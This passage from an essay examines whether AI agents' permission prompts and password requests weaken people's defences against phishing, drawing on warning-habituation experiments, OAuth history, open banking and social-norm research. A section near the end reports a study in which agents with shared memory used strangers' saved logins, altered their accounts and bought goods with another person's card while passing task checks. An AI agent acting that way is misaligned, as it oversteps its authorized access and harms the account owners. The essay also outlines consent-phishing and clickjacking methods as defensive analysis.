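Vance and colleagues conclude that carry-over is greater when a warning looks more like the notification that people are used to. The click-through rates fit this, but they are not strong evidence for it. Only about two people in 60 agreed to save the program file in either position, so the experiment could have missed even a sevenfold change in the odds. The main remaining comparison is between the spreadsheet message and the location request, which differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked. People often share their location with websites, but many have heard that macros are dangerous and might be wary of one even in a box that looked just like the score box. Showing the same request in two designs would have separated these explanations.

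The experiment also measured speed, where the evidence for similarity is mixed. People took about 4.2 seconds to respond to the location request when it came first and 3.1 seconds after 14 score boxes. For the extension request, the time fell from 4.9 to 4.2 seconds, and for the spreadsheet message it did not change. These results fit the conclusion, but people also responded faster to the program-file message, with the time falling from 4.5 to 4.0 seconds. The researchers describe that change as no different from zero, although by their own figures it is statistically significant (p = 0.021).

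Mouse movements suggest that similarity did not drive the carry-over. People who have stopped paying attention tend to move the mouse faster, and after 14 score boxes, participants moved it 37% faster on average across the four messages. If similarity were the cause, the increase should have been largest for the location request. But based on the coefficients in the study's statistical model, the increase was about three times as large for the program-file message as for the location request, and it was also larger for the spreadsheet message. The evidence that some carry-over happened is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depended on how similar the messages looked.

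### Ruling out tiredness and changed beliefs

The duck was there to test whether people were simply tired or rushing by the fifteenth picture. If they were, they should have responded differently to the duck when it came fifteenth than when it came first. But they took about 4.0 seconds when it came fifteenth and 4.2 when it came first, a difference that could easily be chance, and they moved the mouse no faster.

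A change of belief also seems unlikely. The score boxes told participants how many pictures they had sorted correctly, which gave them no reason to think that a strange website should have their location. In a survey afterwards, people reported more concern about the location, program-file and spreadsheet messages than about the score box or the duck, whether their message had come first or fifteenth. Some may not have taken in what they were agreeing to. Among people who saw their message after 14 score boxes, those shown the extension request were far more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than those shown the program-file or spreadsheet message.

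Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have become absorbed in the task, or learned where and when to click. The duck doesn't fully rule out either explanation, because someone who has learned to click a particular button can only use that skill on a message that has the button. Whether people have learned to overlook a message or to click automatically matters for predicting which other requests are at risk, but it may not matter much to a company designing prompts, since people approve the wrong thing either way.

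In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest that people who get used to how a notification looks may also form a schema for dealing with it, a learned sequence of actions such as "box appears, click to dismiss." They might then follow that sequence in a situation where it doesn't belong. To separate the two effects, the researchers planned a brain-imaging study comparing warnings that looked different from the notifications with warnings that needed a different action, such as dragging a slider.

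A longer paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three experiments, two in the field and one using brain imaging. It concludes that carry-over occurs, and that it is reduced when warnings look different from ordinary notifications or when people interact with them differently. It also argues that carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell warnings from notifications. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, field experiments answer one of the main objections to the 2019 study, that people might behave differently in a timed, five-minute online job.

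People surely know the difference between ChatGPT and a text from a bank, but they might still respond too quickly. If conscious recognition doesn't protect them, knowing the difference is a weaker reason to dismiss the worry about agents.

### Consent dialogs that looked like license agreements

Researchers had suspected carry-over for some time. In a 2008 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues describe, some participants ignored a phishing warning because they confused it with one they had seen before, though the study was not designed to test for this.

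*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) used a much larger sample. The researchers showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool 12 versions of a consent dialog, which differed in features such as politeness and button labels. The more a version resembled an end-user license agreement, the long legal text shown when installing software, the more often users consented. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. This surprised the researchers because experiments in social psychology had found that people are more likely to agree to polite requests. Their explanation is that people have seen so many license agreements that they accept anything that looks like one, and that an unusually polite dialog interrupts this habit.

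This would be carry-over on a large scale, among people who cared enough about privacy to use a special tool for it. But Böhme and Köpsell did not measure or vary how many license agreements anyone had seen, so they only presumed the link to past experience. People may also have reasonably inferred that they had to accept. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that declining a license agreement usually means the software won't load, so someone who sees a dialog in that style may assume that this one is compulsory too. Wording that presents the choice as voluntary would correct that assumption, and it did reduce consent. The experiment therefore shows that a familiar appearance can get people to agree to things, but not whether they agree through inattention or because of what they believe will happen if they refuse.

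If a user has learned that an AI agent's task stops whenever they press "Deny," they may come to see "Allow" as the button that makes things work. They could then approve a fraudulent request even after reading every word of it.

### What cookie banners can tell us

Whole populations have had years of practice at clicking away consent requests. After the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about 62% of popular websites in Europe showed a cookie notice, up from 46% that January, according to earlier research cited in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019). If habits carried over strongly between almost any two requests, these banners should have made Europeans more careless about security.

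Utz and colleagues tested different consent banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. About 37% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 3% for a bar at the top. When the boxes for each purpose or company were already ticked, around 30% of phone users accepted everything. When the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1% of visitors did. The researchers also remark that poorly designed notices fuel a habit of clicking whatever makes them go away. That's plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Each visitor saw one version of one notice on one site, usually for a few seconds, so the results don't show how seeing hundreds of banners affects people.

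Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, come closer to testing the effect of repetition. They had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed cookie banners as they browsed and, where possible, passed their choices on to the websites. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time during a week of normal browsing. The researchers also varied how often the banners appeared. One group saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, on 53% of the sites they visited, and the other at most once an hour, on 30% of sites.

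The two groups made about the same choices. The estimates rule out a difference in acceptance of more than roughly eight percentage points, so an effect as large as the 21-point rise for the location request in the 2019 experiment would have shown up. Farronato and colleagues caution that the gap between 30% and 53% may have been too small to matter. Participants may also have seen so many banners before the study that a few more made no difference.

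Even though cookie banners are very familiar, people still took some account of which site they were on. They were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites than on shopping sites, and more willing on sites they knew. In a pilot test, the researchers found no sign that seeing one banner design affected how people responded to the next. These results are mildly reassuring about carry-over.

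Neither study measured security behavior, such as whether people who had dismissed more banners became easier to phish. Researchers could test this by comparing countries, because banners spread unevenly. Utz and colleagues note that in some countries the share of sites with a notice rose by as much as 45 percentage points in 2018. If companies that run phishing tests on their employees have records going back that far, the records could show whether results worsened more in those countries than where banners spread less. The comparison would be rough, because the GDPR changed other things too, including how much security training companies gave.

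Even a clear finding of no effect would be only weak evidence about agents, because cookie banners don't look much like security requests. Utz and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 notices and found that 58% were at the bottom of the page and 93% let visitors keep using the site without answering. Accepting cookies also rarely has noticeable consequences. An agent's request to enter a bank account is much closer to what an attacker would ask for.

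### Which agent requests resemble others

These experiments used score boxes, license-style dialogs and cookie banners, so applying them to AI agents takes some guesswork about which requests people would treat as alike. The table gives a rough assessment, based on how the products worked in late 2026. It covers both how a request looks and what the user does in response, since a similarity in either might cause a habit to carry over.

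| Agent's request | Closest request from elsewhere | Appearance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in to a service to connect it to ChatGPT | Another app asking for access to the same account | Nearly identical | Identical |
| Reply to a text message from a dot | A text from a stranger or a scammer | Nearly identical | Identical |
| Type a password into the cloud browser's form | A sign-in page, real or fake | Fairly similar | Identical |
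| Approve a purchase with a face or fingerprint scan | A phone payment or a bank's approval request | Fairly similar | Identical |
| Approve a saved login in 1Password | A prompt asking the user to confirm a login | Fairly similar | Similar |
| Confirm a payment in the chat | A message asking the user to confirm a payment | Different | Similar |
| Approve a command in Claude Code | Little that most people ever see | Different | Different |

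The closest matches are at the top because the company offering the agent doesn't control what the user sees in those cases. When a user connects an email account to ChatGPT, the email provider draws the approval screen, which would look much the same for any other app, including a malicious one. A phone's messaging app also displays a dot's text the same way it displays a scammer's. A company can make its own permission prompts look distinctive, but it has much less control over how these appear.

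The bottom row matters for interpreting the data on programmers, because a request to run a shell command looks very little like a phishing message. If carry-over depends on similarity, programmers have the most practice at approving prompts, but their habits are the least likely to carry over to the rest of their lives. Consumers see far fewer prompts, but those prompts are more like the requests that attackers imitate. If the mouse movements in the 2019 experiment are a better guide than the click-through rates, though, the difference between shell commands and phishing messages protects programmers less.

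We can put a rough ceiling on the effect. Suppose people normally fall for 1% of the phishing messages they receive, and using an agent multiplies the odds by 2.60, as the score boxes did for the location request. Agent users would then fall for about 2.6% of messages. If 8% of adults use agents, the national rate would rise by about 12%, even with no effect on anyone else. That would be a serious harm, but the real increase is probably much smaller, because the calculation makes the worst assumption at nearly every step. It assumes that a phishing message is as similar to an agent's prompt as one Firefox box is to another, that the effect never wears off, and that people are as hurried when reading their messages as they were when sorting pictures against a clock.

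### How long carry-over lasts

In the 2019 experiment, the warning replaced the next score box, so the results show carry-over within a few minutes but not whether it would last until the next morning. Vance and colleagues mention two processes, habituation and perceptual learning. Habituation usually fades after a break. Perceptual learning, in which the visual system gets more efficient at handling things it sees often, can last a long time. Perceptual learning can also make people treat similar things as the same, and it is more likely to be involved in complex tasks such as using complicated software.

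In the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the students' odds of refusing a forbidden app. If carry-over faded at the same rate, the odds of clicking through the location request would fall from 0.86 to 0.43 after a day, a probability of 30%. That is five points above the 25% who clicked through with no practice, so about three quarters of the effect would be gone.

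On this estimate, someone who used an agent once to book a vacation would face little added risk from a phishing message the following week. But a daily user never gets a long break, and the students' caution kept declining even though they had nights and weekends off. It is unknown whether carry-over builds up in the same way, and Vance and colleagues leave a test with notifications spread over a longer period to future research.

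An agent's effect on habits may depend on how much it adds to the notifications people already receive. An analysis of 40,191 Android users, which Vance and colleagues cite, found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day, not counting apps that flood their users. An agent that asks five questions a day would increase that by about a fifth. In the 2019 experiment, response times to the score box dropped steeply at first but leveled off after about four boxes. If everyday notifications have already had most of their effect, the agent's prompts would make little difference. But most notifications report something, like a new message or a news story, and don't ask for access to an account. Most people have had much less practice with requests for access, so if they form separate habits for those, an agent could change them a good deal.

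Habits may also carry over less between devices. A person might approve an agent's requests on a laptop but get a scam text on a phone, with a different screen and a tap instead of a click. CPS-VO's *The Blurring of Non-essential Notifications and Critical Security Warnings* outlines a Brigham Young University project that set out to study this with eye tracking, including whether phone notifications affect how people respond to warnings on a computer. With agents, any protection from using separate devices may be shrinking, because a dot can now text its user on the same phone that receives the scams.

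## What people learn when legitimate services ask for their passwords

People can become less wary by reasoning sensibly from what they see around them, as well as through habituation, which they don't choose. "Never give your password to anyone else" is a useful rule mainly because honest companies rarely ask, so a request is itself a warning sign. Every honest company that does ask makes that sign a bit weaker.

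Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a sense of how much weaker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the calls, messages and web pages that reach a person are attacks, and that half of attacks ask for a password. If q is the share of honest contacts that also ask, then

P(attack | request) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × q)

Out of 100,000 contacts, 1,000 are attacks, and 500 of those ask for a password. The rest depends on what honest companies do:

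| Honest contacts that ask for a password | Honest requests per 100,000 contacts | Chance that a request is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 495 | 50% |
| 1% | 990 | 34% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 9% |

The first exceptions to the rule that legitimate services don't ask for passwords cause most of the harm. When the rate of legitimate requests rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a request is an attack falls by about 50 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% lowers it by only another 25.

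At a 9% chance of fraud, refusing still makes sense whenever the loss from an attack would be more than about ten times the benefit of granting an honest request, which is nearly always true of a bank account. But someone who always refuses now turns away 4,950 honest requests in every 100,000 contacts, up from 99. People tend to drop rules that keep getting in their way, and they may not replace this one with a careful estimate of the odds.

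### Email passwords and the early social networks

In the mid-2000s, many social networks asked new members for their email address and email password, then logged in to the account and copied the address book so that members could find their friends quickly. The web developer Jeremy Keith called this the "password anti-pattern" (an anti-pattern is a popular solution that causes more trouble than it saves). In Benlog's *The Password Anti-Pattern and the Login Redirection Anti-Pattern* (2007), the cryptographer Ben Adida quoted Keith's main complaint, that asking for Gmail passwords "teaches people how to be phished".

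When the programmer Jeff Atwood signed up for the review site Yelp, it asked for his email password. He pointed out in Coding Horror's *Please Give Us Your Email Password* that an email account is close to a master password, because the "forgot password" links on other sites lead back to it. He also worried that inexperienced users would come to see such requests as normal. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all had policies telling customers not to share their passwords.

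Some companies warned users not to enter their passwords on other sites, but asked for users' passwords to other companies' services. Willison noted in August 2008 that Facebook told members never to enter their Facebook password on another site, but asked them for their email password. A month later, Google was requesting people's Hotmail, Yahoo and AOL passwords, even though Hotmail and Yahoo already offered a way to fetch contacts without a password.

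Most of these companies meant no harm, but their customers couldn't tell which ones did, or who might own the company next. A service called Twply collected more than 800 Twitter usernames and passwords around New Year 2009, and its owner promptly auctioned it off. Messina (2009), in *Twitter and the Password Anti-Pattern*, argued that people had become desensitized because they had handed over passwords many times and nothing bad had happened. He quotes a blog commenter who was nervous about giving a stranger their Twitter password, and someone who replied that "it's not like it's a bank account".

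### Replacing the password with a token

OAuth, the standard that issues scoped tokens, came out of this period. In a statement Willison quoted in 2008, Blaine Cook, who worked on Twitter, said he had worried about "spreading passwords all around the web" if outside apps for Twitter became popular. He and others finished the first version of OAuth at the end of 2007, but the apps were already popular by then, and Cook conceded that many users' passwords were scattered around carelessly.

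Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, sets out the version that followed, with the example of a woman who wants a printing company to print photos she keeps on another site:

1. The printing company sends her browser to the photo site.
2. She signs in there, sees what the company is asking for, and approves it.
3. The photo site sends her browser back to the printing company with a short-lived code.
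4. The printing company exchanges the code for a token, which covers certain data for a certain time.
5. The printing company presents the token whenever it fetches a photo, and the photo site refuses anything the token doesn't cover.

If she had shared her password instead, the printing company could have done anything in her account until she changed it. Changing it would also have cut off every other company she had given it to. A break-in at any one of those companies would have exposed everything the password protected.

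But a token doesn't change what users learn. Adida objected that OpenID, a related system for signing in, got people used to letting any site send them to a login page. A malicious site can send them to a fake page, and he thought that only "security freaks" like himself checked the address. Alex Payne, Twitter's lead developer, had the same worry about OAuth. In the OAuth standard itself, Hardt warns that people may become "inured" to being redirected to pages that ask for their passwords, and that attackers could exploit this.

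People who use OAuth learn a better rule than people who share passwords: "Type your password only on the site it belongs to, even when another site sent you there." This rule is harder to follow than "Never give your password to anyone else," which requires no technical knowledge, because people must read a web address correctly every time.

### Bank passwords

Services kept asking for passwords longest where the company holding the account had little reason to offer a better way to grant access. *Internet Security Rule One* (2012) describes a service that used customers' passwords to log in to their accounts and check whether switching to a competitor would save them money. Its author doubted that the companies holding those accounts would build an interface to help customers leave. AI agents are in a similar position. When a dot looks for a better deal on the user's internet service, the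 current provider has no obvious reason to make that easy.

The biggest case was banking. Budgeting and payment apps needed access to people's accounts, and many relied on intermediaries such as the US company Plaid, which asked customers for their bank username and password and logged in for them. *Plaid is still a phishing site* (2020) complained that this trained even technically skilled people to type bank passwords into a site that was not their bank. Plaid also asked for the one-time codes that banks send as a second check, so people got used to handing over what an attacker needs when a stolen password isn't enough. *Plaid is an evil nightmare product from Security Hell* objected that experts had spent decades urging people to check the domain name before entering account details.

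The European Union regulated the practice through its second Payment Services Directive, with technical rules that took effect in September 2019. A company that reads people's bank accounts needs a license and must identify itself to the bank, and the bank must give it access. The directive still allows a licensed company to handle a customer's bank credentials if it keeps them from everyone else. In effect, the rule for customers is now to share passwords only with licensed companies, rather than never to share them, and few people know how to check a license.

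In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give customers their account data on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule in October 2024, with a first deadline of April 1, 2026. That date passed without effect because a federal court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that the agency sent a new proposal to the White House in August for review, usually one of the last steps before publication. The proposal appears to have still been under review in early December.

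Large banks have been replacing password logins anyway, through private agreements with the companies that want the data. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) attributes this to customer demand and a wish to end insecure practices. The main dispute now is over banks' desire to charge for access. The CFPB has asked for comments on allowing reasonable fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. High fees could tempt companies to go back to logging in with customers' passwords, unless banks block it.

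Shah (2026) points out in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking* that open banking systems still identify customers by username and password, which excludes people who don't bank online. Typing the password on the bank's own page is far better than giving it to an intermediary, but it is also the redirected login that Adida and Hardt warned about.

### Whether anyone became easier to phish

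Critics repeated for more than a decade that legitimate password requests teach people to be phished. Willison suggested in 2008 changing the phrase to "has taught users to be phished". None of these critics offered data, and no published study seems to have tested whether people who had shared their passwords with such services later fell for phishing more often than similar people who had not.

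*The Effect of Repeated Login Prompts on Phishing Susceptibility* (Snyder, Kanich and Reiter, 2016) comes fairly close to the question by testing whether having to log in repeatedly makes people less vigilant. But logging in to a site means giving the password to its rightful recipient, so the experiment can't show what people conclude when a third party asks for their password and turns out to be honest.

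The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that the early social networks did much harm. Under the same invented assumptions as before, someone who is contacted 5,000 times a year receives 50 attacks, 25 of which ask for a password. If honest services also asked this person for another site's password ten times that year, a request would still have a 71% chance of being an attack. Ten seems like a lot, since contact importers appeared mostly at sign-up. But people don't keep a tally, and one request from a famous company might have a disproportionate effect on someone's idea of what is normal.

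There is better evidence on how to end these password requests than on how they affected people. Offering an alternative wasn't enough, as Google's requests in 2008 showed. Twitter was adopting OAuth for apps that connected to Twitter, but it still asked its own members for their email passwords, according to TechRadar's *Exposed*. The effective step was for the company holding the accounts to stop accepting passwords from outsiders. Twitter let apps use either OAuth or passwords for a while, then in August 2010 cut off those still using passwords. Google waited until 2022 to stop most outside apps from logging in to personal accounts with only the ordinary password.

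The practice can be reversed, but after Keith's complaint it took Twitter about three years and Google about 15, and many banks have not finished. We don't know whether the belief reversed too. Nobody appears to have surveyed people before and after honest sites stopped asking for email passwords to see whether such requests came to seem stranger.

### What agents ask for now

AI agents have brought back requests for users' passwords, though in a more careful form. OpenAI tells users not to put passwords and codes in the conversation but asks for them in the cloud browser's sign-in form, so users have to remember which part of ChatGPT may receive them. One-time codes are particularly awkward because banks often send them with a warning not to share them with anyone, and the user reads that warning just before typing the code into a window supplied by OpenAI.

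When an agent uses logged-in sessions, the usual advice is to limit what it can reach. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* suggests giving the agent its own browser profile, with only the accounts it needs. It also advises against using agents to log in to banks, most of which forbid it in their terms. But banks and airlines generally don't offer scoped tokens for personal accounts, so an agent has to go through the login page to work there.

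Good numbers on what people actually do are hard to find. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* says that most people paste a password into the prompt the first time. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, writes that users often give browser agents their credentials so that a task won't stall. Neither gives any data, and Wang was writing for 1Password, which sells a solution. The survey behind Rijo's article found that 40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them, but that is very different from being willing to type in a bank password. A useful survey would have separate questions about passwords, codes and open sessions, and about email, shopping and bank accounts, because someone might happily share one but never another.

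Agents could make honest password requests much more common than contact importers did. In the earlier example of a person with 5,000 contacts a year, a password request had a 71% chance of being an attack. If an agent also asked for a password once a month, that chance would fall to 53%, and if it asked every working day, to about 8%. An agent that stays signed in, or gets its logins from a password manager, would ask far less often. Password requests would then remain a useful warning sign, but more accounts would be left open in the meantime.

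### What happens to the password afterwards

Handing over a password usually has no visible consequences, at least for a long time, so people are slower to learn caution. A password pasted into a chat can remain in the conversation history, in logs, and in the agent's long-term memory, where it keeps notes from earlier tasks to consult during later ones.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested what can go wrong when several people share an agent with a memory, as a family or an office might. In a simulated set of apps with 99 users, they put 763 of those users' past logins into one store. When an agent started a task for one user, the store supplied somebody else's credential for 84.7% of the apps the task needed.

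The agents rarely used those credentials. In 60 tasks with ordinary notes, a DeepSeek model never acted in the wrong person's account. In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's. All seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed every task-completion check.

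Misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one when each note named the login's owner, but much of it came back when the note named the wrong person.

The hard test was deliberately unfavorable, so its rates don't indicate how often this happens to real users, and an agent with a single owner wouldn't have this problem. But the test illustrates why people learn little about this risk from experience. The person who bought the earbuds would have seen a successful purchase, while the person who paid might have blamed a thief. The person who paid would have had no reason to connect the charge with a password they gave an assistant months before.

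### Choosing an agent and answering a stranger

The obvious objection is that using an agent is delegation. People give their accountant their bank statements without becoming more likely to give them to an unexpected caller. The user of an agent has chosen the company, started the task, and sees the request inside a familiar app. A phishing message has none of these features, so a sensible person could treat the two kinds of request differently.

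If people draw that line perfectly, the Bayes argument fails. Suppose again that the share of honest contacts asking for a password rises from 0.1% to 5%, and that all 4,851 additional requests come from agents working on tasks their users gave them. Someone who always recognizes those requests can set them aside, and each remaining request still has an 83% chance of being an attack. But the line has to be very clear. If just one in ten of the additional requests looks unsolicited, that chance falls to 46%.

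The best available evidence on how well people tell real password requests from fake ones comes from password managers, which, like consumer AI products, are tools people choose and trust with their logins. In *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions*, Anliker, Lain and Capkun ran a simulated phishing campaign with 29,800 participants. Their web page imitated a locked password manager and asked for the master password, which unlocks all the others. They detected just over 400 cases in which the participant used a product they could imitate, and more than 30% of those users entered their master password. For one product, the share was up to 58%.

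These people had presumably chosen their password manager with some care, and many would have refused to tell a stranger their master password, but they didn't think they were dealing with a stranger. Choosing a trustworthy tool therefore doesn't protect someone from an imitation of it, and may even make the imitation more convincing. We can't tell from this result how much having the tool added to the risk, because people without a password manager have no master password to lose. Criminals use the same approach. Datadog Security Labs' *Hook line vault* describes emails from October 2025 that told 1Password customers their accounts had been compromised and sent them to fake login pages.

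People may also judge a request more by which secret it is for than by who is asking. *The Security Edition*, from Why is this interesting?, recounts how a scammer phoned the lawyer Pieter Gunst from what looked like his bank's number. The scammer triggered a password reset, which made the bank send Gunst a genuine code. Gunst went along with the call until the scammer asked for his PIN. The article blames legitimate companies that phone customers and ask them to prove who they are. Gunst still had a firm rule about his PIN, perhaps because no honest caller had ever asked him for it. If AI agents routinely ask for passwords and codes, people could become less guarded about those than they are about PINs.

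Remembering that they started a task is probably the most useful way for people to tell an agent's request from a stranger's, but it is becoming less reliable now that dots keep working between conversations. Someone who started one last week may not remember exactly what they asked it to do, and a request that mentions a bill or a booking could plausibly come from it.

### Approving a malicious app

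An attacker doesn't need a password if the victim will approve a token. Hardt warns that someone may willingly grant access to a malicious app because of phishing "or some other pretext". The attacker registers an app with a real provider, gives it a believable name, and sends out a link to the provider's genuine website. If the victim is already signed in there, they only have to press "Allow".

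Most of the usual advice doesn't help against this attack. The address is correct, nobody asks for a password, and a second factor or passkey confirms who the user is without checking whether the app is safe to approve. Hardt also describes a variant called clickjacking, in which a malicious page places the real approval screen, made invisible, over a harmless-looking button, so that the victim approves the request without seeing it.

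In May 2017, an attack of this kind spread through Gmail. People received an email from someone they knew, inviting them to open a document. The link took them to Google's real approval page, where an app its creator had named "Google Docs" asked to manage their email and contacts. If they agreed, the app sent the same invitation to all their contacts. Google stopped the attack within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion accounts, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

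A careful user could have noticed that a document viewer had no need to manage email. Agents weaken that clue because a useful assistant needs to read and send email, see the calendar, and open files. If one in 200 honest apps used to request that much access and one in 20 does now, such a request is only a tenth as strong a sign of fraud as it was. An attacker can also call the app an assistant, which makes the long list of permissions look like what the victim wanted.

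Tokens are still much safer than shared passwords once a user discovers the mistake, because the user can cut off one app without affecting the rest. But the user has to know which app to remove. Changing the password, as people have learned to do after an attack, may leave the token working.

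## How security norms spread and weaken

Agents can change the habits of people who don't use them, but only through other people or the companies around them. Some of this influence comes from beliefs about what others do, which psychologists call descriptive norms, such as "Half my office lets an assistant into their email." Some comes from beliefs about what others approve of, called injunctive norms. The same person can also believe "My office would think it was stupid to let an assistant into your email."

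Beliefs about what others do can probably change faster than beliefs about what they approve of. One conversation over lunch might convince someone that their colleagues all use agents, but disapproval of a behavior can persist even among people who do it. Plenty of people who reuse passwords would tell their children not to. Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, describe "social proof", the tendency to look to others for cues when unsure how to act. Many people are unsure how to act with agents because agents are new.

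Looser security norms could spread to non-users in several ways. A friend may show off an agent, or a colleague may tell a story about one. A product may come with a permissive setting on by default, which can change what people do even if they have no opinion about it. A trusted company may ask for sensitive information, as Google once asked for people's Yahoo passwords.

Watching friends may matter less than one would expect, because security behavior is hard to see. Das and colleagues point out that most security tools sit in configuration menus and change nothing visible. Agent use is partly visible, since someone whose agent found a cheap flight will probably mention the flight, but not that the agent is still logged in to their email. Non-users may therefore hear that agents are popular without learning what their friends let those agents access.

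Strangers can influence people too. Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded*, found that people chose stricter Facebook privacy settings when experts or the general public suggested them. In their review, Das and colleagues describe a small trial of tools that showed people how others had handled cookies and firewalls. Some users accepted the consensus without understanding it, and attackers could have shifted it by acting together. A permission prompt that said "most people allow this" would have the same weaknesses.

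### What friends' behavior changes

The strongest behavioral evidence comes from a Facebook study, *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014). Each of 50,000 users saw one of eight announcements about three optional features. Login Notifications warned users of sign-ins from new devices, Login Approvals added a second factor, and Trusted Contacts let friends help someone recover a locked account. All but one of the announcements mentioned the user's friends.

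The most effective announcement simply gave the number of friends who used security features. It led 37% more people to look at the features than the non-social announcement did. The effect was larger for people with more friends who used them, according to the 2022 review. People who saw a social announcement were also more likely to have adopted one of the features, both a week and five months later.

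The 37% is a relative increase, so if 10% of people would have clicked anyway, a social announcement would have raised that to 13.7%. Among people who went on to look at the features, those who had seen a social announcement were no more likely to adopt one than those who had seen the plain announcement. Knowing about their friends got people to look, but if it had also changed their idea of what they ought to do, one would expect it to have made them more likely to adopt a feature once they looked.

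Messages that don't mention friends can do about as well. In a later Facebook test that the review describes, telling people that account security was their own responsibility raised clicks by 33%, and using their first name raised them by 26%. Studies of password meters, which rate a password as the user types it, have had mixed results. One found that comparing people's passwords with their peers' worked no better than an ordinary meter. Another, with 48 students, found a benefit only when the meter also explained how to make the password stronger.

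The Facebook experiment tested only encouragement to be more careful. No participants saw a message saying their friends had switched security features off, and it would be hard to justify showing one. Using the result to predict how norms weaken means assuming that social influence can make people less careful as effectively as it makes them more careful.

In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, Das reports that for the vast majority of people, having friends who used two-factor login made them less likely to use it, until many of their friends did. The analysis covered 1.5 million Facebook users, according to Das's *Social Cybersecurity*. Das hypothesizes that the first people to adopt a security tool tend to seem paranoid, and others don't want to be like them. This was not an experiment, so people with a few security-minded friends may differ from others in ways that have nothing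 to do with their friends' influence.

If the explanation is right, looser habits could spread more easily than careful ones. Early users of agents seem more likely to come across as busy or good with technology than as paranoid, while someone who refuses to give an agent access to their email might seem fussy. Laura Dabbish, who worked on the Facebook experiment, told Futurum, a careers magazine, that when everyone in a group shares a lot of personal information online, there is pressure to do the same.

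### An experiment in the harmful direction

*Can social influence be exploited to compromise security* (Sarkar, Shakarian and colleagues, 2019) tested whether peers could lead people to worse security choices. In the experiment, 357 people played a bank's security officer, choosing one of six security providers in each of 18 rounds. One provider stopped seven attacks per round, and each of the other five stopped six. Players earned two cents for every attack stopped and saw their results after each round.

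For the first 12 rounds, players chose alone. In the last six, most of them could see the choices of six peers, who were really bots. Some of the bots chose one particular inferior provider, and in most groups the number of bots choosing it grew over time.

By the last round, between 18% and 23% of players who saw these signals had chosen the bots' provider, compared with 9% of players who saw none, which is only about five people. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that social influence can be quite powerful. But 46% of players without signals were not using the best provider, compared with between 31% and 49% of players with them. The bots seem mostly to have steered people who would have chosen an inferior provider anyway toward a particular one. This left them no worse off, because the five inferior providers were equally good.

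When most of the bots backed the inferior provider from the start, 30% of players chose it in the first round, but only 19% chose it at the end. Players could see that the choice was costing them money. Someone who copies a friend and gives an agent a password gets no such feedback, so their initial choice might last longer.

### Security stories

People also learn about security from what happens to others. For *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) asked undergraduates to recall a story they had heard about a computer security problem, and got 301 responses. In a typical story, a friend visited a shady website without antivirus software and ended up with a dead computer. About 64% of the stories came from family or friends, and 95% of the students believed the story they told was true.

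Almost all the students (94%) said the story had changed how they thought about security, and 52% said they had started doing something differently, such as reading email subject lines more carefully. A story with a lesson had more than twice the odds of changing behavior. The odds were 40% higher when the listener thought the teller was knowledgeable. About 45% of the students had passed the story on, nearly always to family or friends. Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education and confirmed many of the findings. Younger and more educated people were less likely to say that a story had changed their thinking.

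These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary story. Rader and colleagues asked each student for the story they could recall most easily, which favors stories that made an impression, and did not check whether the students' behavior had changed.

The survey also asked only about threats. Someone who hears "My agent sorted out my taxes while I was at the gym" could learn that people like them let software into their tax accounts, even though the story isn't about security and the person telling it may not realize it contains advice. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such stories. They are probably less gripping than stories about theft, but there could be many more of them, since most uses of an agent go fine.

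### When nothing bad happens

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept something that breaks its own rules. Her best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle came home safely each time, and the people responsible came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

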